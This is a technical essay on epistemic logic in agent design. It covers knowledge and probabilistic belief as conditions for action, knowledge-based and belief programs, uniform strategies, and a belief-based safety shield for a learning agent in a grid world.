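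The argument still holds if φ is already settled when the agent makes its random choice. Suppose that in some local state the agent goes Up with nonzero probability, and that the monster might be in the cell above. Since the random choice does not depend on where the monster is, there is a possible run in which the monster is in that cell and the agent goes Up. It is therefore not a necessary condition for going Up that the cell is free.

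An ε-greedy learner on the grid gives each of its five actions a probability of at least ε/5 in every local state, so it can obey the rule about free cells only if it always knows that every neighbouring cell is free. With ε = 0.1, an agent that would otherwise wait at a smelly start goes Up or Right with probability 2% each at every step. One of these moves is fatal, so the agent has a 2% risk of death per step while it waits there. A smaller ε reduces this risk but does not remove it. To obey the rule, the learner has to restrict its random choice to moves it knows are safe.

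The argument fails if φ depends on the random choice itself. "The agent goes Up" is trivially a necessary condition for going Up, but an agent that is about to draw a random number does not yet know that it will go Up. A designer can avoid this by having the program store the number before it acts. The action then depends only on the local state, which includes the number, so the action is conscious again. The number gives the agent no information about the monster's position, because the two are independent.

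### Faulty agents and lost messages

Some agents can never obtain the knowledge that the theorem requires. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) studies "byzantine" faults, which can make an agent depart from its protocol in any way and record events that never happened. If every agent may have such a fault, no agent ever knows that an event took place, because it cannot rule out that its own malfunction produced its entire local history. An agent told to fire only if a start signal has occurred could therefore never fire.

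One solution is to apply the rule only to agents that are working correctly. The necessary condition becomes correct → φ, and the agent needs to know only this conditional. Fruzsa and colleagues define belief as K(correct → φ).

An agent in the grid that smells nothing at (1,1) knows that if its nose works, (1,2) is free. It knows this even if the nose is broken and the monster is at (1,2), so it may go Up and die without breaking the weaker rule. Redundancy protects it better. If the agent has three noses and at most one can fail, any two that agree include at least one that works. More generally, if at most f agents can fail, any f + 1 agents that convey the same information include at least one that is correct.

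Agents that must act simultaneously need even more knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob may each fire only when the other does. Alice must then know that Bob is firing, because his firing is a necessary condition for hers. She must also know that he knows that she is firing, and so on. Moses proves that simultaneous actions require common knowledge of their necessary conditions, which means that everyone in the group knows that the conditions hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. If the actions only have to happen in a fixed order, a finite chain of knowledge is enough. For example, the third agent must know that the second knows that the first knows that the condition for the first action holds.

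Unreliable messages cannot produce common knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990) discuss the standard example, the coordinated attack problem, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. Two generals will win only if they attack together, and any messenger between them may fail to get through. General A sends a plan but will not attack without confirmation that it has arrived. General B knows this, so he will not attack unless he knows his confirmation has arrived, which requires another message. No number of messages is enough, so if neither general may attack alone, neither can attack at all.

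### Degrees of belief

A designer who still wants the agents to act has to accept some chance of failure. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, study requirements of the form "when the agent performs α, φ should be true with probability at least p". They assume that there are finitely many runs, each with a known probability above zero, that the agents have a clock, and that α happens at most once per run. The last assumption is only a minor restriction, because a designer can treat "the agent's third move Up", for instance, as a separate action.

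They define an agent's degree of belief in φ as the probability of φ given the agent's local state ℓ:

β(φ) = P(φ is true when the agent is in ℓ | the agent is in ℓ at some time).

The probability of 4/5 that the centre is free after a start with no smell is such a degree of belief. Under these assumptions, β(φ) = 1 exactly when the agent knows φ. Like K, β is defined from outside the agent, so any probability the agent itself stores may be wrong.

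In the main example, Alice and Bob should fire together when Alice receives a "go" signal. Given that Alice fires, the probability that both fire must be at least 0.95. Each message is lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others. On "go", Alice sends Bob two messages. If at least one arrives, Bob replies "Yes" and fires in the next round. If neither arrives, he replies "No" and does not fire. Alice fires whether she receives "Yes", "No" or nothing.

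| What Alice receives | Probability, given "go" | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

Bob receives at least one message with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, so the protocol meets the requirement. But in 0.9% of cases, Alice fires even though she is certain that Bob is not firing. Her average belief when she fires is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which equals the probability that they fire together.

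### Expected belief equals the probability of success

Zamir and Moses prove that this equality holds in general, provided that φ is independent of α given the agent's local state. In every local state ℓ, this means

P(φ and α | ℓ) = P(φ | ℓ) × P(α | ℓ).

The proof splits the cases in which the agent acts according to its local state at the time:

P(φ | α) = Σ P(ℓ | α) × P(φ | ℓ and α) = Σ P(ℓ | α) × P(φ | ℓ).

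The sum runs over all local states in which the agent may perform α. The first step applies the law of total probability. The second uses independence, since once ℓ is fixed, whether the agent performs α carries no information about φ. The last factor, P(φ | ℓ), is the agent's degree of belief in φ at ℓ, so the sum is its average degree of belief in φ when it performs α.

Independence holds if the local state determines whether the agent performs α, or if φ depends only on what has happened up to the time of the choice. It can fail when the action is randomised and the condition is about the future. Suppose the agent is at (1,1) and knows that the monster is at (1,2), and it goes Up with probability 1% and otherwise stays. Before the random choice, it believes to degree 0.99 that it will survive the step, but every time it goes Up, it dies. A designer should therefore require the agent to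 believe that the cell above is free, rather than that the agent will survive. In this example, the agent believes to degree 0 that the cell is free.

The original theorem is the special case in which φ must always be true. An average of numbers that are at most 1 can equal 1 only if all of them are 1, so the agent knows φ whenever it acts.

The equality also shows how to improve a protocol. If Alice does not fire after a "No", she removes the cases that lower the average, and the probability of success when she fires rises to 0.99/0.991, or about 0.999. She loses no successes, because Bob was not going to fire in those cases.

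If an agent reports a probability for a condition, a designer can average the reports made when the agent acts and compare that average with how often the condition is true at those times. A persistent difference shows that the reports are not the agent's true degrees of belief. The reports can be wrong even when the two figures match, because overconfidence in some local states can cancel underconfidence in others.

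### How often the agent must be confident

An agent that only has to meet a required success rate may sometimes act on a weak belief, as Alice does when she fires after a "No". Some institutions do not allow this. A criminal court, for example, may convict only if it strongly believes that this defendant is guilty, and a good record in other trials does not excuse a conviction it believes to be wrong.

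An agent's belief can even fall short of the required level almost every time it acts. In a construction by Zamir and Moses, an agent always acts, and its action succeeds if a hidden bit is 1, which has probability p. In one version, p is 0.95, and in 1% of runs, all with the bit at 1, the agent receives a message proving that the bit is 1. In the other 99%, it receives a different message, and its belief that the bit is 1 is 0.94/0.99, or about 0.9495. The agent succeeds with probability exactly 0.95, although its belief reaches 0.95 in only 1% of runs.

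The belief in this example is only slightly below 0.95, and it cannot often be much lower. If the probability of success is at least 1 − δε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent believes φ to degree at least 1 − ε when it acts. For example, with δ = ε = 0.01, an agent that succeeds with probability at least 0.9999 must believe φ to degree at least 0.99 in at least 99% of the cases in which it acts. Otherwise its doubt, 1 − β(φ), would exceed 0.01 in more than 1% of cases, and its average doubt would exceed 0.0001. Zamir and Moses say that such an agent probably approximately knows φ.

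### Acting on a threshold

A designer may prefer to set a threshold for each action, such as "enter a cell if you believe to a degree above 0.95 that it is free". By the theorem, at least 95% of the agent's moves into new cells are then safe. But the designer usually cares whether the agent survives the whole episode.

In the 7 by 7 grid that Engesser and colleagues used, two monsters occupy two of the 47 cells other than the start and the goal. Before the agent considers any smell, each of these cells is free with probability 45/47, or about 0.957, which is above the threshold. A shortest path between opposite corners passes through 11 of these cells. Of the 1,081 ways to place the monsters, 630 leave all 11 free, so the path is safe with probability 630/1081, or about 0.58. An agent that plans its path at the start and checks each cell separately would approve a route on which it dies 42%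 of the time.

Updating after each step helps only a little. Each cell the agent enters safely slightly raises the probability that any given remaining cell holds a monster, because both monsters must be among those cells. If the agent still ignores smells, after seven safe cells each unvisited cell is free with probability 38/40 = 0.95, which no longer exceeds the threshold. The agent stops there without reaching the goal, and it had only a 72% chance of surviving that far.

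These cells are an instance of the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. Someone who believes every statement this probable believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also knows that one will win. The rule of believing whatever is probable enough is called the Lockean thesis. *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven, presents the paradox as a conflict between this thesis and two other principles. The first is that if two statements are each rational to believe, so is their conjunction. The second is that it is not rational to believe a contradiction.

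Kripke models build in the first of these two principles, so an agent with consistent beliefs cannot believe each of the 47 cells to be free and also believe that there are two monsters. Belief bases have the same limitation. If a designer adds "this cell is free" for every cell whose probability of being free is above the threshold, the base will contradict the background assumption that there are two monsters, so it has to contain only formulas that the agent takes as certain.

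A designer who wants to use probabilities can apply the threshold to the whole plan. The probability that all 11 cells are free is 0.58, so the agent would not set out before learning more. If the agent can check only one cell at a time, each cell needs a much stricter threshold. The probability that at least one of n statements is false is at most the sum of their probabilities of being false. The agent can therefore be at least 95% sure that all 11 cells are free if each is dangerous with probability at most 0.05/11, which means believing each is free with probability of about 0.9955. No cell meets this threshold at the start, but when a reliable nose detects no smell, the belief for each neighbouring cell rises to 1.

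### The complaint that epistemic logic ignores probability

*Is epistemic logic useful for agent foundations?*, a question on an AI alignment forum, gives as one reason against taking courses in the subject that it seems "mostly non-probabilistic" and concerned with a different sort of knowledge from the Bayesian kind. This is a fair description of much of the field, since plain Kripke models do not represent probabilities.

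Logicians have long combined epistemic logic with probability. *Reasoning with Probabilities*, by Pacuit and Sack, takes its language from a 1994 paper by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern. The language has the knowledge operator K and formulas that compare weighted sums of an agent's probabilities with a number, so it can express that the monster is twice as likely to be at (1,3) as in the centre. *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (Wang, 2026) has one operator meaning that an agent assigns a statement a probability of at least θ, and another meaning that the agent is confident of the value of a term, such as someone's income bracket. The second operator's threshold must be above ½ so that two different values cannot both reach it.

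An agent can also assign a probability to whether another agent knows something. In an example from *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026), a bidder's decision depends on how likely it is that a rival knows the item is rare. A commenter on the forum question, who had studied multi-agent systems, found epistemic logic useful because agents that represent what others know can avoid sending them redundant messages.

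The complaint applies more strongly to attempts to explain what knowledge is. *Knowledge is Freedom*, a post on agent foundations, ties knowledge to how an agent's actions could depend on its environment, but explicitly leaves open how to unify this with probability. Zamir and Moses connect knowledge, probability and action precisely, but only after someone has specified the possible runs and their probabilities.

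However, probability cannot simply replace K. As Wang notes, Halpern showed that knowledge should not be identified with belief to degree 1. Suppose a number is drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. The probability that it is not exactly ½ is 1, but ½ remains possible, so an agent that has not seen the number does not know that it is not ½.

Sometimes there are no probabilities to use. Zamir and Moses explain that if nobody specifies how likely Alice is to receive "go", and Bob hears nothing from her, Bob has no defined degree of belief about whether she is firing. He still does not know that she is, because in some possible runs she isn't. They fix all such choices in advance and calculate probabilities separately for each combination. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) uses K for what each process knows and a separate operator for probabilities assigned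 by the environment.

The designer of the grid agent faces the same difficulty if some deployed episodes begin at (2,2) and nobody knows how many. However rare such episodes are, the memoryless agent no longer knows that (2,1) is free. Its degree of belief that (2,1) is free, however, cannot be calculated until someone estimates how often these episodes occur.

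## Decision rules that refer to beliefs

An agent that cannot see the monster can follow the instruction "go Up if you believe that the cell above is free", but not "go Up if the cell above is free", because it can evaluate only the first condition. In general, a decision rests on the agent's beliefs if its condition has the same truth value in any two states where the agent's beliefs are the same. A condition without this property would require the agent to act differently in situations it cannot tell apart.

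### Conditions the agent can evaluate

Engesser and colleagues give a grammar for such conditions, which they call the subjective fragment. For a single learning agent it is

φ ::= △α | □α | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ,

where α is any formula built with ¬ and ∧ from facts and explicit beliefs. Facts may therefore appear only inside △ or □. The condition △pos₁₁ ∧ □¬m₁₂, "you explicitly believe that you are at (1,1) and implicitly believe that (1,2) is free", belongs to the fragment. The condition △pos₁₁ ∧ ¬m₁₂ does not, because ¬m₁₂ stands on its own. Other agents' beliefs count as facts too. "Robot 2 explicitly believes q" is not a subjective condition for robot 1, but "I implicitly believe that robot 2 explicitly believes q" is.

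Their Proposition 10 states that if Base(w) = Base(v), every subjective formula has the same truth value at w and at v. The proof is by induction on the formula. △α is true exactly when α is in the base, so it has the same value at both states. The base also determines which states are accessible, so □α has the same value too. If subjective formulas have the same values at both states, so do their negations and conjunctions.

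The excluded condition fails this test when the agent starts at (1,1) and there is a smell there. The agent's base is {pos₁₁, s₁₁} whether the monster is at (1,2) or at (2,1), but ¬m₁₂ is false in the first case and true in the second.

If only finitely many formulas can occur in a belief base, the fragment can also express every policy that chooses actions according to the base. A designer can pick out each base with a conjunction that contains △α for every formula α in the base and ¬△α for every other formula α that could occur, and then attach an action to that conjunction. The operator □ makes the list of rules much shorter, because the single condition □¬m₁₂ covers every base from which the agent can deduce that (1,2) is free.

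A subjective condition makes a rule executable but not necessarily safe. For example, the agent with the broken nose satisfies △pos₁₁ ∧ □¬m₁₂ even when the monster is at (1,2).

### Programs that test knowledge

Designers can also write conditions about knowledge in the runs-and-systems sense. A program with instructions of the form "if Kφ, do a" is a knowledge-based program. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, illustrate the idea with a sender that has to get one bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages:

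- The sender sends the bit if it does not know that the receiver knows the bit.
- The receiver sends an acknowledgement if it knows the bit but does not know that the sender knows this.

The program does not specify how either agent finds out what the other knows, so its behaviour adapts to the channel. If every message arrives in the round it was sent, the sender sends the bit once and the receiver never has to acknowledge it. If the bit is common knowledge from the start, the sender sends nothing. An ordinary program that repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives would send unnecessary messages in both cases.

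A computer cannot run such a program directly, because the value of Kφ depends on the set of possible runs, which depends in turn on what the program does. Fagin and colleagues define the program's meaning by a test:

1. Assume some system, that is, some set of runs.
2. Work out at each local state which knowledge conditions are true in that system. This turns the program into an ordinary policy.
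3. Generate all the runs of that policy. If they are the runs assumed in step 1, the policy implements the program.

*Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) remarks that this definition appears circular but is "not viciously so". The test has a definite result for any given system, but several systems may pass it, or none may. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)*, explain that this is because agents know less when they can reach more states, and knowing less may lead them to reach more states or fewer.

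### Two implementations, or none

The simplest examples, also from Fagin and colleagues, involve one agent and one bit. The bit starts at 0. In each round the agent can set it to 1 or do nothing, and its local state is just the value of the bit. Let ◇φ mean that φ is true now or at some later time, and consider two programs:

- "If you know the bit will eventually be 1, set it to 1": if K◇(bit = 1), set the bit.
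- "If you know the bit will never be 1, set it to 1": if K¬◇(bit = 1), set the bit.

The agent's local state does not change until it sets the bit, so a policy that ever sets the bit does so in the first round. Only two runs are possible: r₀, in which the bit stays at 0 forever, and r₁, in which the agent sets it in the first round. That leaves three systems to test.

| Assumed runs | K◇(bit = 1) at the start | "Set it if it will be 1" produces | K¬◇(bit = 1) at the start | "Set it if it never will be" produces |
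|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₀ only | false | r₀ | true | r₁ |
| r₁ only | true | r₁ | false | r₀ |
| r₀ and r₁ | false | r₀ | false | r₀ |

The rule "Set it if it will be 1" has two implementations, because it reproduces the assumed system in the first two rows. An agent that never sets the bit complies, because it never knows that the bit will be 1. An agent that sets the bit immediately also complies, because it knows that it is about to set it. The rule "Set it if it never will be" has no implementation, because it does not reproduce the assumed system in any row. An agent that knew the bit would stay at 0 would have to set it, so it could not have known that the bit would stay at 0.

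The problem can also arise without mention of the future. In a program that Knapp and colleagues discuss, a variable x starts at 0, and the agent can neither observe x nor remember anything. It may set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and it may set x to 1 if it knows that x is not 3. If the reachable values are 0 and 1, the agent knows that x is not 3 but does not know that x is not 1. The only change it can make is to set x to 1, which is consistent with the assumption that only 0 and 1 are reachable. By the same reasoning, the reachable values could instead be 0 and 3. The agent cannot tell the moment before it acts from the moment after, so what it knows beforehand depends on what it will do.

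Fagin and colleagues give a more natural example, in which a robot has to stop in a target zone made up of positions 2, 3 and 4 on a track. The robot starts at position 0, and its surroundings push it forward at most one position per round. Its sensor reading is always within 1 of its true position. The robot's local state is the current reading, and its only choice is whether to halt. Its program is "if you know that you are in the zone, halt".

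One implementation halts only when the reading is 3. The position is then 2, 3 or 4, so the robot knows that it is in the zone. A reading of 4 is not enough, because the robot may be at 5, outside the zone. This robot never halts in the wrong place, but in some runs it passes through the zone without getting a reading of 3 and never halts.

The other implementation halts at a reading of 3, 4 or 5. Any reading at position 4 is one of these, so the robot never gets past 4. A reading of 5 therefore means that it is at position 4, and a reading of 4 means that it is at 3 or 4. In each case, the robot knows that it is in the zone only because its own policy would have stopped it earlier. As long as its surroundings keep pushing it forward, it always stops in the zone. Both policies implement the same sentence, so a designer who wrote only that sentence would leave open whether the robot could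 roll through the zone without stopping.

### When there is exactly one implementation

Adding a clock to the robot's local state removes the ambiguity. At time 0 the robot is at position 0. Suppose that at some time it cannot be beyond position 4. If it is at position 4, its reading is 3, 4 or 5, so it knows that it is in the zone and halts. It therefore cannot be beyond position 4 one round later either. By induction the robot is never beyond position 4, and the policy that halts only at a reading of 3 no longer implements the program.

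The same step-by-step construction underlies a general theorem by Fagin and colleagues. A knowledge-based program is represented by exactly one system under the following conditions:

- Its tests contain no temporal operators such as ◇.
- Whenever an agent does not know φ, there is a counterexample no later than the present, that is, a point at which the agent has the same local state and φ is false.
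- Every finite history that the program generates is the beginning of some run that the model allows.

Under these conditions, the histories up to time m determine the result of every test at time m. The results determine the next actions, which determine the histories up to time m + 1. An agent that can read the time from its local state always satisfies the condition on counterexamples, because it considers only points at the present time possible.

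Later work on deriving programs automatically relies on such results. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) considers only programs that have no temporal tests and whose agents have a clock, because these always have a unique implementation. *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine Failures* (2017) uses agents with perfect recall and tests that refer only to the present, which also gives a unique implementation. An agent in the grid that stores its full history meets these conditions, since it can count its steps and its tests concern only the monster's present position.

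These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the blind agent may always set x to 1, may set it to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and may set it to 2 if it knows that x is not 3. The agent has no clock, but Knapp and colleagues show that the program still has a unique solution. The value 1 is reachable, so the agent never knows that x is not 1, which makes 3 unreachable. The agent therefore knows that x is not 3, so 2 is reachable. Their method automates this reasoning by repeatedly computing which states must be reachable and which cannot be. If a program has two solutions, the method leaves some states undecided rather than choosing one.

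### Testing belief instead of knowledge

A program that tests □φ avoids the circularity because the agent evaluates □φ using its belief base and background assumptions that the designer fixes before the program runs. The condition therefore has a definite value for each base, whatever the program does.

Both one-bit instructions become executable if "know" changes to "believe". Let f be an atom meaning "the bit will eventually be 1". An agent that has f in its base and follows "if □f, set the bit" makes its belief true. An agent that has ¬f in its base and follows "if □¬f, set the bit" makes its belief false. The second instruction had no implementation when it referred to knowledge. A belief-based agent may also miss facts that follow from its own policy. The robot on the track would not believe that it is in the zone when the reading is 5 unless its designer told it that it never gets past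 position 4.

Tests can also refer to degrees of belief. Vaishak Belle and Hector Levesque proposed belief programs in 2015 as an extension of GOLOG, a language for programming robots at a high level. Actions and sensors may be noisy, and every test refers to the agent's own beliefs. Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, give the example of a robot looking for coffee on a line. The robot is at position 0 and the coffee is at 2, but the robot believes that it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. Its program has two nested loops:

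- Until you are certain that you are at position 2, repeat the following.
- Use the coffee sensor until you believe to a degree above 0.5 that your position is within 0.5 of its expected value. Then try to move one step east.

Each attempt to move succeeds with probability ½, and the robot cannot observe whether it moved. The sensor reports coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2, with probability 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, and never elsewhere. But the robot believes the sensor is perfect.

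| Stage | Belief in position 0 | Belief in position 1 | Belief in position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After one attempt to move | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| If the sensor then reports no coffee | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| If the sensor then reports coffee | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the first attempt, the robot is at position 1 with probability ½, and there the sensor wrongly reports coffee with probability 0.1. So with probability 0.05 the robot becomes certain that it is at position 2 when it is really at 1. The program then has it try to move east once more before testing for certainty again, so it does not stop immediately. If the first reading reports no coffee, the robot also tries to move again, and then takes a second reading. The probability that one of these two readings makes it certain is about 0.28, and in just over a third of these cases it is in the wrong place at the time.

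Liu and Lakemeyer study how to verify belief programs before a robot runs them. For example, they consider whether the robot will almost certainly come to believe that it has reached the coffee. The robot can believe this while it is somewhere else, so a designer also has to check properties of its actual position. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a belief program has a given property of either kind, but they identify a special case in which one can.

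### Knowing that some move is safe and knowing which

A rule has to specify an action, but an agent that starts in a smelly cell knows only that at least one neighbouring cell is free, not which one.

The same distinction matters in logics of strategic ability, such as alternating-time temporal logic, which have formulas meaning "the agent has a strategy that guarantees φ". If a strategy may depend on the hidden state, the agent at a smelly start has a strategy that always reaches the goal. It goes Right, Right, Up, Up if the monster is at (1,2), and Up, Up, Right, Right if the monster is at (2,1). The agent cannot carry out this strategy, because it does not know where the monster is. Logicians therefore consider uniform strategies, which choose the same action in any two states that the agent cannot distinguish. By Proposition 10, deterministic rules with subjective conditions always give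 a uniform strategy, if two states count as indistinguishable when the agent has the same belief base in both.

A uniform strategy may still succeed only by luck. "Always begin with Right" is uniform and can reach the goal if the monster is at (1,2), but the agent cannot know that it is there. The agent knows that a uniform strategy works only if that same strategy succeeds from every state the agent considers possible.

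The agent has such a strategy if it smells nothing at (1,1), even though no fixed route is safe in all five remaining placements. Every route enters the goal from (2,3) or (3,2), and the monster could be in either. The strategy begins with a step Up to (1,2) and then depends on what the agent smells:

| Smell at (1,2) | Next moves | Next observation | Monster | Remaining moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
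| no | Up to (1,3) | smell | (2,3) | Down, Right, Right, Up |
| no | Up to (1,3) | no smell | (3,1) or (3,2) | Right, Right |
| yes | Down, then Right to (2,1) | smell | (2,2) | Right, Up, Up |
| yes | Down, then Right to (2,1) | no smell | (1,3) | Up, Right, Up |

The agent enters a cell only when it knows the cell is free, and it reaches the goal in all five placements. It does not need to know its whole route at the start, as long as it always knows a safe next move and its observations eventually determine the rest of the route.

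### How much a death counts

The start smells with probability 2/7, and only then does an agent that gambles behave differently from a cautious one, which stays put.

| | Reaches the goal | Dies | Never leaves the start | Successes minus deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 5/7 | 0 | 2/7 | 5/7 |
| Gambling agent | 6/7 | 1/7 | 0 | 5/7 |

Engesser and colleagues measure a policy's utility as its success rate minus its death rate, and by this measure the two agents tie. If a death cancels out d successes, the gambling agent scores 6/7 − d/7, which is better than the other agent's 5/7 only if d is below 1. The logic does not determine d, but permitting only moves the agent knows to be safe amounts to counting a death as worse than any number of missed goals.

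Discounting also breaks the tie, because death comes on the first move and the goal no earlier than the fourth. This has little to do with how bad death is. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Engesser and colleagues use in training, gambling at a smelly start has an expected return of ½ × 0.95³ − ½, or about −0.07, compared with 0 for staying put.

The two agents' rules differ only in their epistemic condition. The cautious agent goes Up only if K¬m₁₂, "I know that the cell is free". The gambling agent requires only ¬Km₁₂, "for all I know, the cell is free". Both conditions can be useful. *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason* (Vezina and Esfandiari, 2022) extends Jason, a language for programming agents, so that plans can test what an agent knows and what it considers possible. In the paper's example, an agent with a map but no coordinates is looking for a dispenser of building blocks. From what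 it sees, it could be in either of two places, and the shortest path leads left from one and right from the other. The agent does not know which direction is correct, so it moves in one that could be. It may go the wrong way, but it never takes a direction that it knows to be wrong. This is sensible when a mistake adds only a few steps.

The cautious rule also works only if waiting is harmless. If the start were slowly flooding, staying put would be fatal too, no action would be known to be safe, and the rule would forbid all of them. The agent would then need a way to compare risks.

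### Vehicles that act on beliefs

In a vehicle, waiting is often impossible and the relevant quantities are continuous. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so that it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The rule "brake when the obstacle is 40 metres away" refers to the hidden state, which here is the true distance. If the distance sensor can be off by 2 metres, a car that brakes at a reading of 40 may have only 38 metres left. The rule "brake unless you believe the distance is more than 40 metres" allows for this error because it refers to belief. If we ignore reaction time, a car that follows this rule and takes account of the 2 metres brakes when the reading falls to 42.

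The car can still crash if its belief about the sensor is wrong. If the true error can reach 5 metres, a reading of 43 may mean a distance of 38. In that case the car follows its rule exactly but does not brake, because it wrongly believes that it has at least 41 metres. The car that wants to turn left in Rakow's example can also collide because of a false belief, if it still mistakes a slow oncoming car for a fast one when it has to decide.

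Rakow also ranks the car's goals instead of weighing them against each other in a reward function. Avoiding a collision ranks above completing the turn, so no gain from turning can make up for a crash. She calls a system autonomous-decisive if it always chooses the actions it currently believes to be best and achieves its goals by doing so. She treats other road users as an adversary, so the car has to succeed whatever they do.

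An algorithm can decide whether such a system exists, given a finite model of the road, the car's goals, the general statements it trusts and the beliefs it can represent. If one exists, the algorithm can also construct a suitable way of forming beliefs from observations. Otherwise, no decision rule based on those beliefs will be good enough, and the designer has to change the sensors, the available actions or the set of beliefs the car can represent.

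## Blocking actions that are not believed safe

It can be enough for a designer to state when each action is allowed, without writing a complete decision rule, and let the agent learn which of the allowed actions to take. Before each choice, a shield enforces these conditions by removing every action whose condition fails. This applies to exploratory actions too, so a shield can protect a learner that would otherwise try a fatal move sooner or later.

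The shield of Engesser and colleagues takes the agent's belief base and the background assumptions, evaluates one subjective formula for each action, and returns the actions whose formulas are true. The formula for Up is

χ_Up = ⋀ (△pos(x, y) → □¬m(x, y+1)),

where the conjunction covers every cell (x, y) that has a cell above it. In words, if you explicitly believe that you are at (x, y), you must implicitly believe that the cell above is free. For an agent at (1,1), all the other implications hold trivially, and the formula reduces to □¬m₁₂. The formulas for the other moves are analogous. Doing nothing needs no condition, because the monster never moves and the agent is still alive in its present cell.

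The formula works only if the agent has a belief about its position. If the base contained no such belief, every implication would hold trivially and the shield would permit every move. A designer can avoid this by using □⋀(pos(x, y) → ¬m(x, y+1)), which means "you implicitly believe that, wherever you are, the cell above is free". The two formulas give the same result when the base contains the agent's position, but the second also restricts the agent's moves when it does not.

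### How a program checks an implicit belief

To evaluate a formula, the program of Engesser and colleagues works through its parts. It looks up △α in the belief base and handles ¬ and ∧ in the usual way. Only □α requires reasoning. Let C be the background assumptions, written as a single formula. The program then does the following:

1. It joins all formulas in the belief base into one conjunction, D.
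2. For every explicit belief △β mentioned in C or α, it adds △β to D if β is in the base and ¬△β if it is not.
3. It tests whether (D ∧ C) → α is valid in propositional logic, that is, true under every assignment of truth values.

The second step is needed because the agent has the same belief base in every accessible state. This step adds nothing in the grid, because neither the background assumptions nor the formulas about monsters mention explicit beliefs.

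An implication is valid exactly when no assignment of truth values makes its first part true and its second part false. The program can therefore pass D ∧ C ∧ ¬α to a SAT solver, which searches for an assignment that makes a propositional formula true. If the solver finds one, the assignment describes a state that the agent considers possible and in which α is false. If none exists, the agent implicitly believes α.

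Suppose the agent smelled nothing at (1,1), went Up and noticed a smell. Its base is {pos₁₂, ¬s₁₁, s₁₂}, and the solver looks for a state with a monster in the cell the agent would enter.

| Move from (1,2) | Cell entered | State found by the solver | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | (1,3) | monster at (1,3) | blocks |
| Right | (2,2) | monster at (2,2) | blocks |
| Down | (1,1) | none | permits |

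The agent can go back Down and try (2,1), as in the safe strategy described earlier.

On the 7 by 7 grid, χ_Up contains 42 tests of implicit belief. But the agent explicitly believes it is in only one cell, so a program that looks up the position first needs at most one solver call for each of the four moves.

### How hard the check is

Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem in NP, the class of problems for which a program can quickly verify a proposed solution. Engesser and colleagues prove that checking formulas without nested □ is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ. A problem is in this class if a program can solve it in polynomial time with polynomially many calls to a solver for NP problems. No call may depend on the result of another, so the program can make them all in parallel and then combine the results.

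"Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as any other in the class. It is this hard even for a single agent and formulas without △. The proof uses questions such as whether the first satisfiable formula in a list is at an odd position. A program can answer such a question by testing each formula separately.

With several agents and nested beliefs, the problem is PSPACE-complete. To check whether robot 1 believes that robot 2 does not believe α, a program must consider every state that robot 1 thinks possible, and in each one look for a state that robot 2 thinks possible where α is false. Each further level of nesting adds another search inside the previous one, but the whole search still needs only polynomial memory. For a single agent with these belief bases, nesting adds nothing, because □□α is true exactly when □α is.

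Even one call to a SAT solver can take exponential time. Liu and Belle (2026), in *Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting*, describe how to do most of this work once, by compiling what an agent knows into a circuit. In one form of this circuit, the branches of every "or" exclude each other and the branches of every "and" share no atoms. Building the circuit may take exponential time, but each later query takes time polynomial in the circuit's size. In the grid, the background assumptions never change, so a program could compile them in advance and set only the values of the agent's position and smell reports at each step. The circuit can also compute probabilities, such as the 1/5 chance that the monster is in the centre after a smell-free start.

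### What the shield guarantees

An agent that chooses only permitted actions never enters a monster's cell if three premises hold at every choice:

- Every formula in the belief base is true.
- The background assumptions are true.
- Each move leads only to the cell that its condition checks, or leaves the agent where it is.

The first two premises imply that all the agent's implicit beliefs are true, so a cell it believes to be free is free. The third implies that going Up cannot take the agent anywhere else. All three premises hold by construction in the simulation of Engesser and colleagues.

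The first premise applies to stored reports as well as new ones. If the monster could move, a correct report of no smell at (1,1) might be out of date three steps later, and the shield would still use it. The third premise fails on a slippery floor where Up sometimes carries the agent two cells. The designer would then have to require □(¬m₁₂ ∧ ¬m₁₃) at the start, and this formula is false even when (1,1) doesn't smell.

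A missing background assumption makes the shield stricter, because the solver then has more states to choose from. Engesser and colleagues' printed list of the agent's assumptions includes the number of monsters and the smell rules, but omits that the start is free. Suppose the list is taken literally, and an agent goes Up from a smell-free start and notices a smell at (1,2). A monster at the start, (1,1), would explain both observations, so the shield would block even the way back, and the agent would be safe but never reach the goal. A false assumption, on the other hand, can make the shield permit a fatal move.

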